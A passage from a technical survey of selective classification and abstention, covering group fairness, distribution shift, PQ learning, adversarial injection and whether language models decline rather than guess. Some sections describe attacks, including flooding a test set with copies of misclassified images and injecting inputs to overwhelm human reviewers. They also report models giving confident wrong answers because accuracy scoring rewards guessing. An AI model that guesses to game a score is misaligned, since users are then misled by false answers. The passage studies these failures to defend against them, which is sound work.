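| Adult (income, by sex) | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.887 | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
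| CelebA | 0.852 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

Sufficiency training had the smallest gap on every dataset. On Adult, it lowered accuracy by more than four points. The researchers had created the imbalance in that test by keeping only 50 high earners of one sex. The large accuracy gains on CelebA are surprising for methods that add a constraint to training, and may mean the ordinary network was a weak baseline.

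### Separate thresholds

Users who can't retrain the model can give each group its own threshold. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) let the user choose the coverage for each group and require the same share of positive answers in every group. The optimal rule abstains when the posterior falls within a band whose position and width depend on the group. Estimating the bands requires only unlabelled data, but the classifier needs each person's group as an input at prediction time. Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that the method assumes that whoever handles the rejected cases does so accurately and fairly.

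A separate threshold for each group cannot fix a poor ranking within a group. In group B of the example above, every increase in the threshold lowers accuracy, so the only safe choice is to reject the whole group. Even if the group's mean margin were +0.25, the classifier would have to reject 98% of the group to reach 80% accuracy, and all but about one image in 20,000 to reach 90%.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how much separate thresholds for each group reduce coverage on multiple-choice questions. They grouped questions by subject and difficulty and certified a threshold for each group from labelled examples. When the mix of groups changed moderately, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, two of the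 three models never exceeded it in 500 trials on ARC-Challenge, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. The exact guarantee requires separate labelled data for each level of the grouping, but the version used for these results reused the same data across levels.

Small groups are hard to certify. With a 10% error limit and an overall failure probability of 5% split over five groups, each group needs at least 44 answered examples, even if all the answers are correct. Broad groups meet this requirement more easily, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that checking only broad groups leaves disparities between smaller subgroups unaddressed.

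### Limits on the errors in each class

When the group of concern is itself a class, such as patients with a rare disease, no extra group labels are needed. Kalan and colleagues limit the error rate separately for each of two classes. They learn one region of inputs per class, which must contain at least a set share of that class, such as 95%, and the classifier abstains where the regions overlap. If the regions come from a family of functions with VC dimension d, the abstention rate can come within about √(d/n) of the lowest possible, and no method can guarantee a gap of smaller order in general. The error rates of the learned regions may slightly exceed the limits.

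For training, two scores f₀ and f₁ define the regions, and an input is in the overlap if neither score is negative. With φ(u) = max(0, 1 + u), Kalan and colleagues replace the overlap with either max(0, φ(f₀) + φ(f₁) − 1) or φ(f₀)·φ(f₁). At f₀ = 2 and f₁ = −1, the classifier doesn't abstain, but the sum gives a loss of 2 while the product gives 0. The product therefore matches the goal better, though it is generally not convex. These are the abstention rates for a 5% error limit in each class:

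| Dataset | Thresholds on estimated probabilities | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral Column (spinal disorders) | 35% | 31% | 26% |
| MAGIC (telescope events) | 60% | 51% | 43% |
| Phoneme (vowel sounds) | 56% | 53% | 45% |
| Sensorless Drive (motor conditions) | 28% | 6% | 2% |

Average errors were near or below the limit. The probabilities in the first column come from a different kind of model, so some of the improvement in the other columns may be due to their neural networks.

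The limits apply to all members of a class, including the rejected ones. If the product loss on MAGIC rejects 43% of each class, a 5% error rate over the whole class means about 9% of the answers are wrong.

Limits on each class also don't protect a group within a class, such as patients with effusion but no device. A separate limit for every combination of label and feature could protect such groups, but it would again need group labels and enough examples of the rarest combination. The Waterbirds dataset has 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Certifying a 5% error rate takes 59 correct answers on new images, so even 56 new images of waterbirds on land would be too few.

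## Which methods and guarantees hold under distribution shift?

Distribution shift can invalidate the error limits described so far and make confidence scores worse at finding errors. Some researchers have therefore designed scores for shifted data, while others have looked for guarantees that still hold under a shift.

### Ranking by a likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2026), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat abstention as a statistical test. For a fixed classifier, let p_c(x) be the density of the inputs it labels correctly and p_w(x) the density of those it labels wrongly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that accepting x when p_c(x)/p_w(x) is above a threshold lets through the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of correct ones.

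This ratio gives the same ranking as the chance of error. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, Bayes' rule gives

p_c(x)/p_w(x) = (chance of being right on x / chance of being wrong on x) × (1 − a)/a.

If a classifier is 80% accurate overall and has a 95% chance of being right on x, the ratio is 19 × 0.25 = 4.75. The lemma therefore gives the same ranking that Franc and colleagues derived, and is mainly useful for suggesting new ways to estimate it. Under covariate shift, the chance of being right on a given input stays the same, so the ideal ranking does too. But an estimate from training data can still be poor where training inputs were rare.

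Heng and Soh sort the training examples into those a network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, then estimate the ratio from the network's internal features.

- Δ-MDS finds the centre of each class separately for the right and the wrong examples. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest "wrong" centre minus the squared distance to the nearest "right" centre, with distances scaled by how much the features vary.
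- Δ-KNN finds the distance u to the k-th nearest right example and the distance v to the k-th nearest wrong one. Its score is log(v/u).

If k examples with d features lie within a radius of u, this suggests a density proportional to 1/u^d, so the density ratio is proportional to (v/u)^d. If u = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the score is 0.41, but with 500 features the implied density ratio would be about 10^88. The score is therefore useful for ranking but not as a probability.

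Heng and Soh prove that Δ-MDS is optimal if the features follow Gaussian distributions, and that Δ-KNN is optimal if the data are unlimited. They also prove that MSP is optimal for a calibrated classifier, but their definition of "calibrated" requires MSP to equal the true probability of being correct on every input, which is much stricter than ordinary calibration.

Their best scores add the margin between the top two logits to one of the distance scores. The margin comes from *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, which proposes scores for "generalized selective classification", where one score must handle ordinary inputs, covariate-shifted inputs and inputs from unseen classes.

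### Do the new scores help because of the shift?

The main tests used ImageNet and shifted versions of it, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. Each shifted version was mixed with ordinary ImageNet images. The networks were a version of CLIP and a conventionally trained classifier called EVA. The table gives the normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and about 1 for a random one. The averages include the ordinary images and cover seven datasets for CLIP and four for EVA.

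| Score | CLIP, ordinary images | CLIP, average | EVA, ordinary images | EVA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.264 |
| Distance to all training examples (KNN) | 0.643 | 0.474 | 0.321 | 0.282 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.230 | 0.225 | 0.187 | 0.188 |
| Logit margin | 0.246 | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.172 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.166 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.157 |

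Separating the training examples that the classifier got right from those it got wrong roughly halved the normalised AURC of the distance score for CLIP. But more than four-fifths of the improvement from MSP to the best combination came from switching to the logit margin, which needs no training data. For CLIP, the best combination also improved on MSP at least as much on ordinary images as on average. The new scores therefore seem to rank errors better in general, rather than resist shift in particular.

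On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination, Δ-MDS plus MSP, had a normalised AURC of 0.387, slightly better than MSP alone (0.401) or the margin (0.410).

Δ-KNN plus margin also needs labelled examples to beat the margin alone. On ordinary ImageNet with CLIP, its AURC was 0.0398 with all the training data and 0.0481 with about one image per class, almost the same as the margin's 0.0483. All these results measure ranking, so they do not show whether a threshold chosen before a shift would still give the same error rate afterwards.

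### Rejecting unreliable probabilities

Sometimes the user wants a trustworthy probability rather than a label. Suppose a model gives two equally large groups of patients a 30% risk of lung cancer. In the group scanned on a familiar machine, 30% develop cancer, but in the group scanned on a new machine, 50% do. Abstaining on the second group makes the stated risk correct for the patients who still get one. A confidence threshold can't separate the groups, because both have the same score. Chow's rule with c = 0.2, for example, would reject both.

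Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, aim for selective calibration, which means that among accepted inputs with a predicted probability of α, a share α should be positive. They keep the model fixed and train a separate selector on many altered copies of the training data, some of which make the model's probabilities unreliable. The selector learns to reduce calibration error on accepted inputs while keeping coverage above a set level.

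On kinds of alteration the selector had not seen, this method lowered calibration error, averaged over coverages, by 18% to 25% compared with baselines such as confidence. Fisch and colleagues state that success on a new kind of shift is not guaranteed. The result depends on how well the simulated alterations represent the real ones.

### One rule for likely errors and unseen classes

Chow's rule uses the class probabilities of the training population, so it doesn't account for the chance that an input belongs to none of the known classes. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023) derived the rule that accounts for both this chance and the risk of misclassifying an input from a known class.

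Let m(x) be the largest class probability if x belongs to a known class. Among inputs that look like x, let there be ρ(x) from unseen classes for every one from a known class. An error on a known class has a cost of 1, abstaining on a known class costs c, and answering on an unseen class costs e. Abstaining on an unseen class is free. Per input from a known class, the expected costs are

answering: 1 − m(x) + e·ρ(x)

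abstaining: c.

The classifier should therefore abstain when

m(x) < 1 − c + e·ρ(x).

This is Chow's rule with a threshold that rises for unfamiliar inputs. The table uses c = 0.2 and e = 1.

| m(x) | ρ(x) | Threshold | Chow's rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | answer | answer |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | answer | answer |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | answer | abstain |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.10 | answer | abstain |

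The two rules differ less than they seem to. If abstaining incurs a loss of c on every input and answering on an unseen class counts as an ordinary error, e becomes 1 − c. The condition is then m(x)/(1 + ρ(x)) < 1 − c, where the left side is the probability that the answer is right in the new population. So Chow's rule is still optimal if it uses the new population's probabilities instead of the training data's.

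MSP cannot provide these probabilities, even if it matches the training population exactly. If ten known classes are equally likely for each of two images, MSP is 0.1 for both, even if one image almost certainly belongs to a known class and the other to a new one. Narasimhan and colleagues also say that the optimal rule can be the opposite of MSP, rejecting inputs when MSP is above a threshold. But that threshold varies by input, so a high MSP alone does not indicate an unseen class.

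The rule requires an estimate of ρ(x) for classes missing from the training data. One method collects unlabelled inputs during deployment, which are a mixture of known and unseen classes, and trains a model to distinguish this mixture from the training data. This gives the ratio of the mixture's density to the training density. Where no unseen classes occur, the ratio equals the share of known classes in the mixture.

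If that share is 0.9 and the ratio at a new image is 2.4, the density of unseen classes there is (2.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 15 times that of known classes. *SCOD* (2024) also estimates this ratio from unlabelled data and inserts it into the optimal rule.

### When the estimate of familiarity is poor

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, had already combined confidence with familiarity in a score called SIRC. With MSP as the measure of confidence, it rejects inputs for which

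(1 − MSP) × (1 + e^(−z))

is large, where z is a rescaled measure of familiarity. For familiar inputs the second factor is close to 1, so the ranking is almost the same as MSP's. Xia and Bouganis chose this form to catch more unseen classes without mixing up right and wrong answers on known ones.

SIRC's product differs from the optimal sum when an unfamiliar input gets high confidence. An unfamiliar input with an MSP of 0.99 and a second factor of 5 scores 0.05, while a familiar input with an MSP of 0.80 scores about 0.20. SIRC therefore rejects the familiar input first, even if the unfamiliar one almost certainly belongs to an unseen class.

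But the optimal form works well only with a good estimate of ρ(x). Narasimhan and colleagues compared the two forms on ImageNet using two measures of familiarity. One is the overall size of the network's features, and the other, the "residual", is the part of the features outside the usual directions of the training data. Half of the test images came from unseen classes. For four of the eight test sets, the table gives the area under a risk–coverage curve that counts both kinds of mistake. Lower is better.

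| Unseen images | MSP | SIRC, size | Sum, size | SIRC, residual | Sum, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The sum with the residual was the best method on five of the eight sets and worse than MSP on the other three. With feature size, the sum was worse than MSP on all eight, while SIRC stayed within 0.012 of MSP. SIRC's form is theoretically wrong, but it limited the damage from a poor measure of familiarity.

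That protection isn't reliable either. In Heng and Soh's tests with CLIP, SIRC had an average normalised AURC of 0.819, more than twice that of MSP. Someone who doesn't know which unseen classes will appear can't safely choose among these scores.

### Reweighting the labelled examples

A certificate from old labelled data can still hold under covariate shift if one knows how much more or less common each input has become. If P is the training distribution, Q is the new one, and w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the density ratio, then the error rate under Q equals the average over P of w(x) times the error, so one can estimate it by weighting each old example by w(x).

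In the earlier hospital example, the share of clear scans fell from 90% to 50%, so clear scans get a weight of 0.56 and blurry ones a weight of 5. The weighted error rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 1% + 0.1 × 5 × 10% = 5.5%. This is the correct error rate after the shift, and calculating it requires no new labels.

Large weights make the estimate less precise. With these weights, a thousand old scans give about the same precision as 360 scans from the new mixture. Guarantees can weaken even more. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, adds 3.9 percentage points to the observed error for 1,000 unweighted scans at 95% confidence. If weights can reach 5, it adds 19 points, and reducing that to 3.9 would take 25,000 scans. Sharper inequalities reduce the effect of large weights but do not remove it.

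The method also needs the density ratio to be known and bounded. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that much of the theory assumes Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for some constant M. If the new hospital uses a type of scan that the old data lack, reweighting the old data cannot make up for the missing examples. If the ratio has to be estimated, the certificate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

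### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, removed both requirements by letting the classifier abstain. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and P and Q may be completely different. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs to answer. With high probability, two statements must hold for a chosen ε:

- an input from Q gets a wrong answer with probability at most ε;
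- the classifier rejects an input from P with probability at most ε.

The limit on rejections concerns the training distribution P because no useful limit can hold for every Q. If Q contains only inputs unlike any training example, the classifier may have to reject them all. When the distributions overlap, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between any set of inputs' probabilities under P and Q. For a change from 90% clear scans to 50%, it is 0.4. A second bound, which is often tighter, is that the rejection rate grows at most Λ-fold if no input becomes more than Λ times as common. With Λ = 5, a rate of 1% under P means at most 5% under Q.

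Unlike selective risk, the error limit in PQ learning counts wrong answers as a share of all inputs from Q, including rejected ones. If the classifier answers only 2% of the inputs, an error rate of 1% means that half of its answers are wrong. PQ learning therefore gives no useful guarantee about individual answers when coverage is low.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works with a class C of two-class classifiers that contains the true labelling rule f.

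1. Find a classifier h in C that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Search C for a classifier that agrees with h on every labelled example and disagrees with it on as many still-accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.

Since f fits the labelled examples, it is always a candidate in step 2. So when the search stops, f disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, which limits the errors. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round rejects a labelled example, so the classifier also rarely rejects new inputs from P.

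Intervals on a line show how unlabelled data help. With only negative training examples, the error-free classifier described earlier had to reject every new input. Suppose Rejectron gets the same training data and 1,000 test inputs, 200 of which lie in one gap between neighbouring training examples. An interval covering this gap fits the training data and disagrees with the answer "negative" on 20% of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects the gap. If no other gap holds more than 50 test inputs, it stops at ε = 5%. The true interval must lie within a single gap, so answering "negative" outside the rejected gap causes at most 50 errors.

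### The price of arbitrary shift

For n labelled and n unlabelled examples and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron has an error rate under Q of at most 2ε* and a rejection rate under P of at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals (d = 2) and δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee only that errors are at most 26% and rejections at most 13%. With a million of each, these bounds fall to about 3% and 1.5%.

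Ordinary noise-free learning has an error of order d/n, which shrinks much faster than √(d/n). Rejectron's rate is slower because it may use up to 1/ε classifiers to decide what to reject. This raises the bound on rejections to order d/(nε), and setting this equal to the error ε gives √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

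The guarantee holds even when an adversary who knows h, f and the algorithm chooses the test inputs. An attacker who finds one misclassified image can fill the test set with near-copies of it, and a selector that evaluates each image separately accepts either all of them or none. Rejectron can detect the suspicious cluster because it uses the whole test set to choose which images to reject.

An experiment simulated this attack with a test set of handwritten letters, half of them ordinary and half nearly identical copies of misclassified letters. SelectiveNet rejected 24% of the test set, hardly more than the 21% it rejected on ordinary letters. The paper reports an error rate of 76.8% for SelectiveNet, which may refer only to the copies. It can't be the rate for the whole test set, because SelectiveNet accepted most of the ordinary letters and classified those almost perfectly. A simple method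 related to Rejectron trains one model to tell test inputs from training inputs. With a suitable threshold, it kept both errors and rejections low.

The theory assumes realizability, meaning that some classifier in C labels every training and test input correctly. This excludes label noise, new classes and changes in the labelling rule. If the best classifier in C errs on a share η of both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% at η = 1% and 10% at η = 8%. Most of the datasets in this report contain some label noise, so the main theorem does not apply to them as stated.

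Rejectron is also hard to compute, because it has to find the classifier with the fewest errors on artificial data, which is usually NP-hard. Kalai and Kanade's Slice-and-Dice algorithm needs only a "reliable" learner, one that avoids one type of error almost completely. The algorithm splits the inputs by their predicted label and, within each part, repeatedly trains classifiers to pick out test inputs while flagging almost no training inputs. It then rejects whatever they flag. Kalai and Kanade also proved that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner, so no weaker learner would be enough.

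The same idea extends to sequences of decisions, such as driving. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train a policy to imitate an expert and compare it with other policies that fit the same demonstrations. The policy stops at the first step where any of the others disagrees with it. For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the sequence, provided the total cost of a sequence stays bounded.

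### Refusing the whole test set

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner accepts or rejects the entire test set instead of abstaining on individual inputs. It again gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. If it accepts the test set, it returns a classifier that answers every input.

| | PQ learning | TDS learning |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reject | single inputs | only the whole test set |
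| Promise about errors | at most ε of inputs from Q get a wrong answer | if it accepts, at most ε of inputs from Q get a wrong answer |
| Promise about rejection | rejects at most ε of inputs from P | accepts if Q = P |

The acceptance guarantee is weak because a TDS learner may reject even when the shift is harmless. In the hospital example, it could reject all the scans because some are blurry.

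Any PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner if we run it on the unlabelled test inputs and refuse the whole set when it rejects too many of them. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved the converse for learners that must work for every training distribution. When a TDS learner refuses, it has in effect detected a difference between samples from P and Q. If it used m examples, this yields a test that distinguishes a single input from P from one from Q with an advantage over chance of order 1/m.

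The algorithm combines many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier. Others contain almost only test inputs, and the algorithm rejects all inputs there. The rest contain almost only training inputs, so any answer there causes few errors under Q.

The two tasks are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in computing time. An efficient TDS learner for linear classifiers that works on every training distribution would also solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. Efficient algorithms exist for training distributions with a convenient shape, such as a Gaussian. Klivans and colleagues also give an efficient PQ learner for linear classifiers. This learner may query the labels of inputs it chooses, but only before it receives the test set.

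### Detecting deliberate attacks

A classifier could also defend against small adversarial changes to images by rejecting the altered images instead of labelling them correctly. Many attempts at this have failed, although it sounds easier than correct labelling. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the proposed detectors they examined.

Florian Tramèr, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), explained why detection is hard. Suppose a classifier with a detector withstands changes of up to size r. It labels the original image correctly, and after any such change it either gives the right label or abstains. One can then build a classifier that withstands changes of up to r/2 without abstaining:

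1. Take the image, which an attacker may have changed by up to r/2.
2. Search all images within r/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within r/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within r of the original, so its label must be correct. A detector that withstands changes of 8/255 per colour value therefore implies a classifier that withstands 4/255. If nobody has come close to building such a classifier, there is reason to doubt a claim to have built the detector.

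The search would take far too long in practice, so detection could still be easier than the reduction suggests for a computer with limited time. The reduction also assumes that the detector is fixed before the attack, so it does not apply to Rejectron, which chooses what to reject after seeing the whole test set.

### Inputs injected into a stream

Many systems have to answer inputs one at a time and never see a complete test set. In the adversarial injection model, most inputs may come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others, and the learner never finds out which are which. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution. After each round the learner sees the true label, which always follows some rule in a known class of VC dimension d.

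If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, the adversary can do little harm. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give an algorithm which, over T rounds and for any β > 0, makes at most

d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes

and on average at most 2T/β abstentions on genuine inputs. For d = 3, T = 10,000 and β = T, this means at most 96 mistakes and two abstentions.

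The algorithm keeps track of all rules that fit the labels so far and measures how much uncertainty they leave. For each new input, it computes the uncertainty that would remain under each label. If both values are high, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty. Each mistake divides this uncertainty by at least 4/3. Because the uncertainty starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1, the algorithm can make only a limited number of mistakes.

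The total number of mistakes and charged abstentions is much higher when the learner doesn't know the distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that this total must be of order √T, even for some classes with d = 1. For T = 10,000, their construction divides the stream into about 100 blocks of 100 rounds. In each block, the inputs come from about 100 possibilities, only one of which is positive. One randomly chosen block is genuine, and the adversary injects all the others.

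The learner cannot tell which block is genuine, so each abstention has a 1% chance of being penalized. Predicting "negative" has a similar chance of being wrong until the positive input appears, and in many blocks it never appears. Every choice therefore adds about 0.01 to the expected loss per round, or about 100 in total. What the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next.

Blanchard and colleagues then showed how far a learner can reduce mistakes by abstaining more when the adversary fixes the injections in advance. For any α from 0 up to 1, a learner can keep mistakes to order T^α and charged abstentions to order d·T^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. They prove similar bounds against an adversary who reacts to the learner, but only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

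All these results require every label to follow one rule in the class. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels and compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best rule in the class. The algorithm uses many pairs of functions, each of which bounds some of the possible rules from below and above. A pair predicts a label where its two functions agree and abstains elsewhere, and the algorithm reduces its influence after each mistake.

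| What the learner knows or assumes | Mistakes | Charged abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution known, labels follow a rule in the class | order d·log T | at most 2 on average |
| Distribution unknown, labels follow a rule, injections fixed in advance | order √(dT) | order √(dT) |
| Distribution unknown, labels arbitrary | order T^(2/3) more than the best rule | order T^(2/3) |

The last two rows show choices that balance mistakes and abstentions, and the last row omits logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the class. Montasser's result applies to linear classifiers and some neural networks with threshold units, even if the adversary reacts to the learner.

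It is reasonable to assume that abstaining on injected inputs carries no penalty when abstaining only means waiting, but less so when a human must review each abstention. An attacker could then overwhelm the reviewers by injecting thousands of doubtful inputs, while the learner still met all of these bounds.

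## Do language models abstain when they would be wrong?

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and can abstain by writing that it doesn't know. Coverage, selective risk and the AUROC for errors still apply, but only after a judge has marked each answer right or wrong. The judge, often another language model, also makes mistakes. If 2% of a model's answers are wrong and the judge mistakenly marks another 2% as wrong, the measured selective risk is twice the true one.

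### Where does the confidence come from?

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right, but multiplying a language model's token probabilities gives the probability that it writes an exact text. Suppose a model would write "1912" with probability 0.45, "In 1912" with 0.30, "It was 1912" with 0.10 and "1913" with 0.15. The most likely text has probability 0.45, but the three texts that give the year as 1912 have a total probability of 0.85. At c = 0.2, Chow's rule would abstain if it used the probability of the most likely text, but answer if it used the total for the year.

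One can also ask the model how sure it is, check whether repeated answers agree, or train a small extra network (a "head") to predict errors from the model's internal features.

The simplest sign that a model may be wrong is hedged wording, but it is a poor guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The hedges therefore carried some information, but their AUROC for errors was only 0.56. These figures imply that discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate from about 44% to about 40% and reduced coverage to 83%. The test measured hedges that the models added unprompted, so confidence stated on request may be more useful.

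### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

The tests that announce a confidence threshold t, described in the first section, use a different scale from Chow's costs. Subtracting each score from a perfect 1 and multiplying by 1 − t converts one into the other:

| Response | Score | Shortfall from 1 | Shortfall × (1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | 0 | 1 | 1 − t |
| Wrong | −t/(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t) | 1 |

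The last column is Chow's cost table with c = 1 − t. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t.

Jiang's result that abstaining brings no gain up to t = 1/2 applies only to questions with two possible answers. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is correct about once in 365 tries, so declining is better than guessing whenever t is above roughly 0.3%.

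### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. This is the same score with t = 0, so a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Some guess always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best response.

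Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always answers | 64 | 36 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

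They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they carry a large one. An equivalent rule gives partial credit of t for abstaining and nothing for an error. If t is 75%, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

### Why models have false answers to give

Scoring can explain why a model doesn't decline, but not why it produces a false answer in the first place. Kalai and colleagues trace this to pretraining, which fits a model to a large body of text. Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. They turn the model into a classifier that calls a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test it on an equal mixture of statements from the training text and random false ones. If the training text contains no errors, the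 share of false statements that the model generates is at least

2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text.

The factor of 2 arises because a false statement that the classifier accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's error rate, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. The classifier can also err by rejecting true statements. If δ is small, the model gives the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the text. The true ones among them account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so false statements get the rest. A model that always writes "I don't know" avoids the bound because it is badly calibrated.

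For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory estimates that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem's guarantee is weaker because it subtracts an error term that shrinks slowly with the number of training examples, N. Even with δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of only about 8% at N = 1 million and about 19% at N = 1 billion. The theorem covers only pretraining, and later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

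### Would a better score change behaviour?

To test how scores treat a method that reduces errors, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The published average scores imply these results when the question doesn't mention any scoring rule:

| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with check | Coverage, plain | Coverage, with check | Selective risk, plain | Selective risk, with check |
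|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 99% | 70% | 28% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 93% | 56% | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 96% | 51% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 67% | 54% | 45% | 37% |

The check lowered both selective risk and accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Between a fifth and a third of the withheld answers would have been right. For all four models, withholding them is therefore better than giving them once t is above about 0.35.

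Stating the penalty in the question also helped by itself. At t = 0.5, the average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at t = 0.9 means fewer than 90% of the answers given were right.

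Accuracy scores provably reward guessing, but it has not been proven that this is why models still guess. The experiment changed prompts and scores but did not train any model under a different score. These four models also date from 2025. Newer models differ widely in how often they guess, even though their developers compete on many of the same tests, so those tests evidently don't determine how often a model guesses.

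### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, in free text and without tools such as web search. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of these on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. It is called the guess rate here, although some wrong answers may be false beliefs rather than guesses.

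In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guess rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" reasoning effort and the Google models at "high", Argon's top setting, so the amount of computation behind these figures differs.

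A model can easily get a low guess rate by declining every question, so the guess rate has to be read together with accuracy. The test also has a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, which is the threshold score at t = 0.5. The other columns below follow from the published figures for three models and are in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at t = 0.5 | At t = 0.75 | At t = 0.9 |
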